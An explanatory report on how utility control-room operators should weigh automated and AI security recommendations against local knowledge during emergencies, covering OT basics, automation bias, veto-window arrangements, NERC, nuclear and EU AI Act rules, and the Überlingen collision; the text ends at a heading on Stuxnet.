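# Automated security recommendations and operator judgement in infrastructure emergencies

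## Control rooms, automated security advice and local knowledge

Power and water utilities and pipeline companies run their equipment from control rooms, where a few operators watch screens and send commands to sites that may be many miles away. Some control-room software now proposes actions as well as displaying readings. An *automated recommendation* is any action that software proposes to an operator, whether it uses fixed rules, statistics or AI. A *security recommendation* is an automated recommendation meant to stop or limit a cyberattack, for instance by disconnecting a network or blocking a command. Such advice can conflict with what the operator knows about the site, and an emergency leaves little time to resolve the conflict.

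In a hypothetical case, monitoring software at a water utility flags an unusual remote login during a heavy overnight storm and recommends cutting all remote access. The operator on shift knows that the road to one pump station is flooded, so a contractor is working from home and restarting the station's pumps remotely each time they trip. Cutting access would leave the district behind the station without water pressure, but if the login belongs to an intruder, leaving access open would let the intruder keep a path to every pump in the system. The login records contain nothing about the flooded road, and the operator can't be sure that the login is the contractor's.

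### From the sensor to the operator

*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how these parts work together in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which it began revising in January 2026. The basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, then makes the correction. These loops run continuously, in cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and most need no human attention during normal operation.

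Utilities with scattered sites add a supervisory layer, usually a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A server in the control room polls the field sites at set intervals, every five or sixty seconds in NIST's examples, and displays the results. The operator can then change set points or send commands, and urgent alarms from the field can arrive between polls. The operator therefore sees the sites through messages that are always slightly old and may have travelled by radio, telephone line or satellite. Field sites often have a separate connection for remote diagnosis and repair, which is the one the contractor is using in the storm.

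Many field devices carry their own programming and can act without instructions from the control room. This is important for *isolation*, which means cutting OT off from other networks while trying to keep the service running. A pump station with a working local controller may run for days without a network link, but not if someone has to restart it every half hour. The same recommendation to isolate can therefore cause little disruption at one site and serious disruption at another.

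Security priorities also differ between office computing and OT. In an office network, the main worries are data theft and tampering, and a short outage is a nuisance. For OT, NIST treats safety as the overriding concern, typically followed by integrity (readings and commands are what they should be) and availability (the system works when people need it), with confidentiality last. This is because a valve that closes at the wrong moment can hurt someone directly, while a stolen pressure reading seldom does. The guide states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Rebooting a machine, a routine fix in an office, may not be an option when the machine is running a continuous process, and operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

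Security recommendations still matter under that rule, because an intruder can endanger safety by changing alarm limits, interfering with safety equipment or feeding false readings to the display. But the ranking means that disconnection needs its own justification. NIST describes how the loss of a microwave link used for grid control could leave a large generating unit offline and a substation without power. The resulting imbalance could spread into blackouts that reach water treatment plants. A defender who disconnects such a link in a hurry might cause the same harm as an attacker who breaks it.

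### What the software recommends, and from what data

Most security recommendations take one of five forms.

| Recommendation | What it does | Data it typically rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Cuts OT off from other networks | Network traffic, login records, malware on a connected office network |
| Block | Stops one command, user or connection | The command's content and origin, compared with what the rules permit |
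| Shut down | Stops a process or takes equipment out of service | Process readings outside their limits, signs of tampering with a controller or safety system |
| Patch | Replaces software that has a known flaw | An inventory of devices and versions, matched against published flaws |
| Restore | Reloads a device from an earlier copy | Differences between the running program or settings and a copy known to be good |

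Most of these data describe computers. Of the five, only a shutdown recommendation normally draws on readings from the physical process, so the other four can be well founded about the network without indicating whether the town has water.

Prompt patching is a sound habit in office computing, but it needs more care in a plant. NIST calls unpatched software one of the greatest vulnerabilities a system can have. It also says that both the vendor and the plant's owner should test an update thoroughly before anyone installs it, since OT often runs custom programs, sometimes on operating systems that their makers no longer support. A recommendation to patch tonight may correctly identify a flaw but leave too little time for testing. Restoring a controller from a backup can also cause problems, because if engineers changed a set point after the last backup, the controller will return to the old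 one.

The software behind the advice also varies. The oldest and simplest kind is fixed protective logic. A protective relay, for example, opens a breaker when the current passes a limit. A safety instrumented system, common in chemical plants and refineries, brings a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep it separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in one does not disable the other. Fixed protective logic acts without making a recommendation, and the operator learns of the action afterwards. It does not distinguish an attack from a broken part, because the safe response to the reading is the same in both cases.

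Anomaly detection works from learned patterns. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes one common method, the autoencoder. This neural network compresses a set of readings and then tries to rebuild them. Engineers train it on typical behaviour, so it rebuilds typical readings well and unusual ones badly. The software raises an alert when the distance between the readings *x* and the rebuilt version *x̂*, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖, exceeds a chosen threshold. A large distance means that the readings are unusual, but the cause could be an intruder, a new pump or a flooded substation.

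A language-model adviser takes alarms, logs and manuals as text and produces an assessment or a suggested action in plain language. In an August 2025 review, ERCOT saw a possible role for such models in giving near real-time guidance during extreme weather. It also listed their weaknesses: little training data from the power industry, no built-in safety limits, a poor fit to physical principles, and partly random output. Models have improved since then, and some of these weaknesses have probably lessened, but even the most capable model will not account for a road closure that nobody has entered anywhere.

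Agents go further and carry out actions themselves. Lee, who heads the OT security firm Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that some early adopters are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Dragos sells monitoring for such sites, and Lee gives no count of them, so his claim supports little more than that some operators are trying this. An adviser and an agent may run on the same underlying model, but the adviser can only recommend cutting remote access, while the agent has permission to cut it. That permission is a reason for care. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, points out that trouble in a system with active control can escalate before operators notice.

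### The stages of automation

It helps to ask which part of the work the software has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide that work into four classes of function:

1. gathering information,
2. analysing it,
3. deciding on an action,
4. carrying the action out.

Each step can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate different steps to different degrees. In the storm, the monitoring software has gathered the login records, classed one login as suspicious and selected a response, leaving only the last step to the operator. A more modest design would stop after the analysis and report a login from an unfamiliar address. The operator would then have to think of responses, which might include phoning the contractor.

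Under the model, "a human makes the final decision" can describe very different jobs. An operator who has seen the underlying records can judge the analysis, but one who sees only a recommendation and a button can judge only the conclusion. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do and can add new coordination work. Their main test for choosing a level of automation is its effect on human performance.

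A high level of automation can be appropriate. The protective relay is fully automatic at all four stages, and few engineers would want it otherwise, since no person could read the current and open the breaker in time. The relay makes a narrow decision using rules that engineers set in advance. Cutting all remote access to a utility is a much broader action, and the harm it does depends on what else is happening at the time. The model accounts for this difference because its secondary tests include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of the action are.

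### Local operational knowledge

*Local operational knowledge* is what the people running a site know about its present state, quirks and surroundings that the software may not. It can be decisive, but different kinds of local knowledge can be wrong in different ways.

Some local knowledge concerns the current state of the plant, such as which pump is out for repair, which valve a crew has set by hand, and who is logged in and why. This knowledge becomes outdated fastest. A contractor may have finished twenty minutes ago and left the session open. The operator may also know that a contractor should be connected without knowing whether a particular login is the contractor's. An intruder with a stolen password would look much the same. The display is not an independent check either. NIST warns that an attacker may send false readings to the control room to hide a change or to provoke the operator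 into a harmful action.

Operators may also know about quirks that nobody wrote down. OT components often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, which gives them plenty of time to develop oddities: a level sensor that reads high in heavy rain, or a pump that won't restart unless someone closes a valve first. Software trained on the site's data may flag the sensor readings as an anomaly and have no record of the pump problem. But quirks get repaired, sometimes on another shift, and people go on believing in them. A familiar quirk can also mask tampering, because "that sensor always does this" is usually true and will be the first explanation that comes to mind.

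Other knowledge concerns events outside the data, such as a flooded road, a crew working on a line, or a hospital that has just switched to its last generator. A program has no access to these unless somebody connects a source or types them in. Some events also fall outside the historical record. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, according to slides by Kroposki (2025), who directs a power systems centre at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. A typical winter peak was 57 gigawatts and an extreme one 67. A model fitted to earlier winters would have been working beyond its examples, and so would a person relying on experience. Reports from outside can also reach the control room second-hand and late, so a crew reported to be on a line may already have left it.

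### Automation bias and disuse

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output, or the absence of it, instead of checking other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. In the storm, an operator who cuts the access because the software recommends it, without calling the contractor, makes an error of commission. On a quieter night, an operator makes an error of omission if an intruder logs in, the software raises no alert and the operator takes this as proof that all is well. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found the bias in experts as well as beginners.

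*Disuse* means ignoring automation that would have helped, often after many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), trace many of those false alarms to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering the *base rate*, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the software examines. Real intrusions are rare among logins, so a detector tuned to miss none of them may produce a long run of alerts about contractors and forgotten passwords, which the operator reasonably learns to dismiss.

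Disuse is easy to confuse with an *override*, an operator's decision to reject, reverse or change what an automated system proposes or does. An operator who phones the contractor, confirms the login and keeps the connection open has overridden the recommendation after using it. An operator who dismisses the alert unread has also overridden it, but this is disuse. The logs may look identical in both cases, and so may the outcomes if the login was harmless.

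### What an emergency changes

All of this applies on an ordinary day, but an emergency makes it harder, first of all because there is less time. An operator can cut a connection in seconds, but finding out who is on the other end may take ten minutes that the operator also needs for dealing with the storm.

Emergencies also make the data worse. Kroposki points out that even regular weather can set off large numbers of control-room alarms. A severe storm can also take down radio links and sensors, so that parts of the display freeze or go blank. Pumps run at odd hours, staff log in from unusual places, and readings leave their normal range for reasons unrelated to an attack. An anomaly detector trained on calm weeks is therefore likely to raise more false alerts during a storm, when nobody has time to investigate them. The same unusual activity would make a real intrusion harder to pick out.

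Interrupting a service does more harm in an emergency. A pump station that could stand idle for an hour in dry weather may then be all that keeps a district supplied, or keeps sewage out of its basements. Leaving an intruder connected is also more dangerous, since the same pumps are a more valuable target for someone who wants to do damage. Because either mistake can do more harm, an emergency gives no general reason to favour the operator over the software, or the reverse.

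NIST recommends designing OT systems to degrade in steps, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation. *Manual fallback*, running the service by hand or with simple local controls, can make isolation tolerable because the service no longer depends on the severed link. But each step gives more work to people who are already busy, and manual operation usually requires somebody on site. At the invented pump station, that person would have to reach the pumps across a flooded road.

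## Settling before an emergency who has the final say

A utility can decide before an emergency whether operators may refuse the software's advice, so that an operator with ten minutes to trace a remote login doesn't spend three of them working that out. It has to decide this separately for each action, because it may be sensible to let software make the final decision on opening a breaker but leave the decision to cut off a pump station to a person.

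### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody responds | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The operator must approve | Nothing | Slow threats, and actions that could do wide harm |
| The operator has a veto window | The action goes ahead when the window closes | Threats that may outrun a busy shift but leave time for a check |
| The system acts and reports | The action stands until someone reverses it | Fast threats, and actions that are easy to undo |
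| The system acts with no override | The action stands until preset conditions clear | Threats faster than any person, and narrow, well-tested actions |

A *veto window* is a fixed time in which an operator can stop an automated action before it proceeds. An operator can also refuse an action that requires approval, but if nobody answers, that action doesn't happen, whereas an action with a veto window goes ahead. Suppose a lone operator in a storm misses one alert in five. If actions require approval, one real attack in five meets no response, whereas with a veto window, one recommendation in five takes effect unreviewed. Because real intrusions are rare, most of those unreviewed actions will cut off somebody harmless.

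The arrangements also appear on the ten-level scale in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the human. At level 10 it ignores the human.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar scheme for AI in critical infrastructure. Service restoration requires human approval, a supervisor can interrupt predictive maintenance, and millisecond load balancing is fully automated. In a fourth mode, human-in-command, people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds within which the software works. Deciding which arrangement applies to which action falls under this mode. The scheme draws on literature and standards, and no trial has tested it. Sharma and Pursiainen also note that one system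 may need several modes at once, or may need to switch between them. For example, a utility could let software isolate a station in calm weather if no operator vetoes the action within a set time, but require approval once the shift supervisor declares a storm.

### Comparing the time before harm with the time a person needs

The choice depends heavily on three durations. Let *H* be the time from the alert until the harm occurs, *J* the time a person needs to notice the alert, check it and decide, and *A* the time the action takes to work. Approval is feasible only if

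*J* + *A* < *H*.

A veto window of length *W* has to be long enough for the person and short enough for the threat:

*J* ≤ *W* ≤ *H* − *A*.

If no value of *W* meets both conditions, the operator has a veto in name only.

A short circuit can damage equipment in well under a second, so an operator has no time to approve a protective relay's decision to trip a breaker. The relay and breaker typically clear the fault in about a tenth of a second.

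Automatic load shedding is a little slower. When a large power station disconnects from the grid, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, 60 hertz in North America. If it falls far enough, more generators disconnect to avoid damage and the grid can collapse. To prevent this, relays at substations cut off preset blocks of customers as the frequency falls past set thresholds. This may all happen within seconds, too fast for anyone to discuss which district to cut. Engineers still control the outcome, but they do so months earlier, when they set the thresholds and decide which feeders to spare because they supply hospitals. Restoring power afterwards is slower, so an operator can approve each step.

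Network isolation usually allows more time. In the storm case from the previous section, using invented figures, the utility's engineers estimate that an intruder with that login would need at least 40 minutes to learn the system and send a harmful command. Cutting the connection takes one minute. The operator needs five minutes to get to the alert and ten to reach the contractor. The window must therefore last between 15 and 39 minutes, and the utility might choose 20.

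The 40-minute figure is weak because an intruder's speed depends on skill and on how long they have already been inside, so engineers can't calculate it the way they calculate how fast a fault heats a cable. An intruder who mapped the pumps last month might need five minutes, which is too short for any veto window. The utility then has to choose between letting the software cut access at once and accepting the risk while somebody checks.

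Cutting access first is more attractive if the operator can check and reconnect before the disconnection causes harm. The storm-hit pumps trip about every half hour. If the contractor restarted them five minutes ago, the operator can probably cut access, make the call and reconnect before anyone loses water, but probably not if the last restart was 25 minutes ago. The software could apply this rule if somebody gave it the restart times and explained why they matter. Isolation can also proceed in steps, so a narrower action may avoid the dilemma.

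The time test can only rule out arrangements. When a person has time to judge, the utility must still ask which mistake would be worse and how often the software is wrong. It should also consider how an intruder could exploit the arrangement. If odd-looking traffic reliably triggers an isolation that nobody can override, an intruder could cut off a pump station just by producing such traffic.

### The joint principles of December 2025

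In their guidance on AI in OT, issued on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, by which they mean the physical safety of people and property around the equipment. They advise infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and to involve operators and engineers in decisions, especially for critical actions. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT environments.

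Their stated reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and that it can invent plausible but false information. Newer models weaken the first reason, but the guidance also lists concerns that depend less on a model's general ability. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes, auditors may struggle to trace why it chose an action, and staff who rely on it can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

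The sentence about language models applies only to making safety decisions. The agencies define safety and security separately, so, read literally, it does not cover a model that recommends blocking a login. In the storm, though, blocking that login could leave a district without water. It is more sensible to judge an action by its consequences than by which department bought the software. Elsewhere, the agencies accept AI recommendations that support an operator's decision rather than make it.

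The agencies want contracts to specify when the operator can switch off a vendor's AI features. They also recommend fixed thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control, and logs that record the AI under its own identity so that a reviewer can tell its actions from a person's. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. Its version history lists only the initial text, with no revision in 2026.

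### Existing rules on refusing an instruction

Power companies already have rules about when one party may refuse another's instruction. These rules are part of the mandatory standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the high-voltage grid. The standards deal with instructions from people, but a NERC white paper on AI gives operators the final input.

NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires power plants and local distributors to follow instructions from the transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage lines in their area. The only exceptions are when they physically cannot comply or when complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A recipient that cannot comply must tell the transmission operator, and one that refuses because of a requirement must be able to produce a copy of it. The version of IRO-001 that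 NERC filed in 2015 gives the same grounds for refusing an instruction from a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region.

A plant operator who thinks an operating instruction unwise still has to carry it out, because disagreement is not one of the grounds for refusal. This makes sense because the transmission operator can see power flows that the plant operator can't. Software that examines login records has no comparable view of the grid, and it can't issue operating instructions. NERC's glossary defines these as commands by operating personnel and excludes even a discussion between people about possible options. An operator therefore needs no ground under TOP-001 or IRO-001 to refuse an automated recommendation.

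A utility can still borrow the procedure of giving a reason for refusing, telling the other party promptly and keeping a record. The four kinds of requirement would already cover many sound refusals, since leaving a district without water is a safety matter and running a pump dry is an equipment matter. Machine advice requires one more accepted reason, that the recommendation depends on information the operator has checked and found to be wrong. This reason is less necessary for a transmission operator's instructions, because the recipient can point out the error and the person who gave the instruction can withdraw it.

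TOP-001 also requires transmission operators and balancing authorities, which match generation to demand, to give their control-room staff authority to approve planned outages of monitoring equipment, control equipment and the associated communication channels. A security team therefore needs the control room's agreement before taking such a channel down for scheduled patching. If an unplanned outage lasts 30 minutes or more, the company must notify its reliability coordinator and the neighbours it knows to be affected. The standard sets no separate procedure for an urgent disconnection during a cyberattack.

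Another NERC rule, *IRO-014-3*, covers cases where reliability coordinators disagree about whether an emergency exists. They must carry out the plan of the coordinator who identified the emergency, unless it would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Deferring to whoever raises the alarm is reasonable among professionals who seldom do so without good reason. If the same rule applied to an intrusion detector with many false alerts, operators would have to follow the software in nearly every dispute.

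US nuclear regulations set out when a reactor's staff may break the plant's own rules. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a licensee may take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection may be immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

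Regulators have had to explain what it means to require approval from "at least" a senior operator. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff wrote in a draft notice, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that the decision passes to more senior personnel if they are available. These personnel need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template had called for both the emergency director's decision and a senior operator's approval, and the staff treated the additional approval as permitted but not required. A utility writing its own rule for machine advice has reason to require both, because a senior manager has a wider view of the consequences but may know less about which valve the crew has set by hand.

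Section 50.54(x) would be a poor test for refusing ordinary advice. Licence conditions are binding, and engineers and regulators have analysed them in advance, whereas nobody has reviewed an anomaly detector's output in this way. It would be strange if an operator could dismiss a false alert only in an emergency and when there was no alternative. The test suits the rarer act of bypassing an automatic protection that the utility has deliberately put beyond routine override. There it makes sense to require immediate need, no acceptable alternative and approval from a second qualified person.

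Nuclear rules sometimes allow an automated system, rather than a person, to refuse a demand. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, which apply to reactors licensed under the newer Part 53, allow a plant to adjust its output to outside demand if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse demands that threaten safe operation. Regulators treated a machine's refusal as equal to a person's for this narrow purpose, where refusing keeps the plant within safe limits.

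### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

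Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not ban fully automated operation. An operator can be able to override a system without having to approve each action, so software that acts and reports could satisfy Article 14 if the operator can reverse what it did. High-risk AI with no override would be harder to defend. The requirement mostly doesn't apply to conventional relays, because the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

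It is less clear whether a security adviser counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A tool that only looks for suspicious logins and recommends blocking them therefore falls outside this category, and Article 14 does not apply to it on that basis. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on the high-risk categories make the same distinction.

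Whether a cybersecurity tool counts as a safety component depends largely on the word "solely". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, redefines a safety component as one that is there to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second part of the definition can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. A tool that watches both logins and pump pressures, and can stop the pumps, is hard to describe as solely a cybersecurity product. A tool that only cuts network links is easier to describe that way, even though a mistaken cut could endanger people. The recital and the draft guidelines exclude such a tool, but a recital cannot overrule the Act's operative text, and the Commission may still change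 its guidelines.

The Annex III obligations do not apply yet. The amending regulation moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep supplying identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. In 2028, a utility could therefore install a high-risk system whose design did not have to meet Article 14.

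The amended Article 4 imposes a lighter duty that covers security tools regardless of category. Organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. European utilities that want an enforceable right to override a security product will have to write it into the contract.

### Überlingen and the view that a person should always prevail

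A utility might prefer a simpler policy in which a person's decision overrides the software's whenever the two disagree. A case from aviation severely tests this policy.

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while working two positions alone because a colleague was resting. Maintenance had disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds after that instruction began, the collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend, while the Boeing's crew followed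 TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS's advice was correct for the aircraft's relative positions, and the controller had less information. The two TCAS units exchanged data directly and coordinated their advice so that one aircraft would climb while the other descended. The controller's radar picture refreshed more slowly and did not show what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision, and the controller did not take in the message.

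If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev, following the controller's instruction, would have passed roughly 1,000 feet beneath it, a normal separation at that height. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. A policy of always putting human instructions first would not have prevented this, since the Boeing's crew had received no contrary instruction and had no reason to ignore TCAS. Whichever source has priority, everyone involved needs to know it in advance. The German accident investigators found in their 2004 report that the rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory.

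The International Civil Aviation Organization tightened the rule in November 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller stops trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The pilot can therefore still refuse a TCAS instruction on safety grounds similar to those in TOP-001.

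Aviation could adopt this rule for reasons that don't all hold elsewhere. TCAS has one task, keeping two aircraft apart vertically. It typically issues its instructions 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, which is too late for two crews and a controller to discuss what to do. Large airliners carry equipment built to common standards, and crews practise the response in simulators. An unnecessary instruction usually causes only a brief change of height. TCAS also measures the other aircraft's position without relying on the controller's radar.

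Automatic load shedding shares several of these features, including a narrow task, a short deadline and settings that the companies agree beforehand. A recommendation to isolate a water network shares few of them. The software may have no information about the pumps, a false alarm can cut off a town, and neighbouring utilities may run products that respond differently to the same traffic. An intruder may also be trying to provoke the response, a problem TCAS's designers did not have to treat as central. The Überlingen collision is therefore no general reason to obey security software, but it does show the danger of letting the security team and the control room act on opposite instructions. For example, the security team might cut remote access just as the control room, relying on that access, sends a crew away from the station.

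### What a written authority rule needs

A rule that an operator can use at three in the morning should fit on one page. A sample rule for the storm-hit water utility might read as follows.

| Item | Sample entry for cutting remote access to pump stations |
|---|---|
| Named roles | The shift supervisor decides. If the supervisor is unavailable, the senior operator on duty decides. The security analyst advises. |
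| Grounds for refusal | Cutting access is impossible, would endanger people or equipment, would break a legal duty, or depends on a fact that the decider has checked and found wrong. |
| Time limit | The supervisor decides within 20 minutes of the alert. After that the software cuts access, except at stations on the storm list, where access stays open and the alert goes to the duty manager. |
| Escalation | If the supervisor and the analyst disagree, the duty manager decides within ten minutes. The supervisor's decision stands in the meantime. |
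| Good-faith protection | The utility will not discipline anyone for a reasonable decision made under this rule and recorded at the time, whether they followed the software or refused. |

The rule should assign roles to posts rather than named people, who may be on holiday when an emergency occurs. It should also set a minimum qualification, as the nuclear rule does by requiring a licensed senior operator, and specify whether a more senior manager needs the postholder's agreement. CISA and its partners recommend clear roles because they also help avoid confusion about liability after an incident.

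The grounds for refusal are those listed in TOP-001, plus the extra ground for false premises. To use that extra ground, an operator must have checked that the premise is false. Remembering that a contractor was due to log in is a reason to phone the contractor, but the operator can refuse only once the call has confirmed it. The rule should cover what happens if the contractor doesn't answer, which is quite likely on a stormy night.

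A time limit needs a default for when it expires, and the default can differ between stations. The sample lets the software act at most stations but keeps access open where a disconnection would quickly leave people without water. Like other local knowledge, the storm list will go out of date unless somebody maintains it.

A rule for escalating a decision should set out what operators do until they get an answer and give them a reliable way to reach the person who decides. On the night of the Überlingen collision, controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. A cyberattack could likewise take down the office phones or the messaging system that a utility uses to reach its duty manager, so the rule should include a second means of contact that doesn't use the same network.

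The rule must protect operators whether they follow a recommendation or refuse it. If an operator must justify every refusal in writing but can comply with one click, the paperwork will push tired people towards compliance. TOP-001 requires the recipient of an instruction to provide the evidence for refusing it. That suits instructions from someone with a wider view of the grid, but software has not been shown to deserve the same deference. During the emergency, one line in the log should be enough for either choice, with a fuller explanation to follow. The "just culture" principle in EU aviation law offers a model for the limits of this protection. It shields front-line staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not excuse gross negligence or wilful violations. A utility can promise this protection only in its own disciplinary decisions, and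 the rule should tell operators that the promise does not bind regulators or courts.

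## Checking whether a recommendation is sound

An authority rule names the person who decides, but that person still has to find out whether the recommendation is sound. In the storm case, the shift supervisor has 20 minutes, while a full investigation of one login can take a security team days. The supervisor therefore needs a few questions that are quick to answer and could change the decision.

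### Five questions for the first few minutes

1. What exactly does the software propose to do, and to which equipment?
2. What observation triggered the recommendation?
3. How old are the data?
4. Did anyone test the software in conditions like tonight's?
5. What independent evidence can arrive before the deadline?

A recommendation to "cut remote access" could mean ending one session, blocking one account or disconnecting every pump station. In the storm, the software flags one login as suspicious but recommends blocking everyone. An operator who notices this can ask whether a narrower action would deal with that login.

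The second question is what the software detected, as distinct from what it concluded. "Stolen password" is a conclusion, and the observation behind it may be only that the contractor's account logged in at 2:10 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. That could happen if a flooded road forced the contractor to work from somewhere else. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to request outputs that document how the system reached its decision, though they also call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for OT. If the software can't show what it observed, the operator can judge the recommendation only by the software's past accuracy.

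The operator compares the time on the alert, the time of the station's last message and the current time to judge how old the data are. The flagged session may have ended ten minutes ago, and when a radio link fails, some displays keep showing the last value they received. Threat lists also go out of date. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, lists internet addresses that attackers used and the months when they used them. Some are listed for only a month or two. The attackers leased their equipment from hosting companies, so an innocent customer may now have one of those addresses. The agencies advise investigating an address before blocking it.

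Operators can't work out during an emergency which conditions the software was tested under. Engineers have to write them down beforehand, perhaps as a line on the alert screen such as "not tested with more than three stations on backup radio". During a severe storm, the answer to the fourth question will often be no. When it is, the recommendation may still be right, but the vendor's accuracy figures no longer apply.

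Independent evidence usually takes the longest to get, so the operator should seek it first. In the storm, that means calling the contractor and working through the other four questions while the phone rings.

### What counts as independent evidence

Two sources are independent if a single fault or intruder could not easily make both of them wrong. If the control-room display, the supervisor's tablet and a language model's summary all take a tank level from the same transmitter, they count as one source, because a faulty transmitter would make all three wrong. Asking a second AI model to read the same alert has the same weakness.

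| Source | What it can settle | How it can turn out not to be independent |
|---|---|---|
| A local gauge | The real pressure or level | It is a digital readout of the same transmitter |
| A field crew | Whether a pump is running and how a valve is set | The crew reads the station's screen and doesn't look at the equipment |
| A neighbouring utility | Whether the same logins or pressure changes appear elsewhere | Both utilities use the same product or threat list |
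| The account holder | Who is logged in, and why | The operator rings a number supplied in the alert, or the holder is describing a different session |

CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Nobody can read a gauge or listen to a motor at the flooded pump station, but a separate electricity meter could still show whether the pumps are drawing power, as long as its readings reach the control room by another route.

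When phoning the contractor, the operator should use a number from the utility's own records and ask an open question, such as which pump the contractor last restarted and when. A contractor could truthfully answer yes to "Are you logged in?" while an intruder is using another session. If doubt remains, the contractor can log out briefly while the operator checks whether the flagged session disappears.

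A short call can resolve a computer-generated alert. Cincinnati's pilot warning system for contaminated drinking water included software that looked for unusual patterns of illness. *Identifying water contamination* (Haas and colleagues, 2011) describes an alert that led to a 15-minute conference call. The water utility reported nothing unusual in the water or its equipment in the area, and the participants attributed the alert to a heat wave. The call was useful because the utility's information was independent of the health data that had set off the alert.

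Stronger evidence may arrive too late for the first decision. EPA's *Evaluation of the Sampling and Analysis Component* (2015), which covers the same pilot, explains that water samples can identify a specific contaminant and often its concentration, but it does not class sampling as early detection. An operator with 20 minutes can send for a sample but will have to decide before the result arrives.

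People on site can also replace a failed source of information. CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021) describes a wastewater plant in Maine where ransomware hit the SCADA computer in July 2021. Until staff restored the computer, operators ran the treatment system under local control and made more frequent rounds, which gave them readings that didn't pass through the infected machine.

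### Stuxnet's false readings

The clearest example of an attacker sending false readings to a control room is Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two different attacks from its code.

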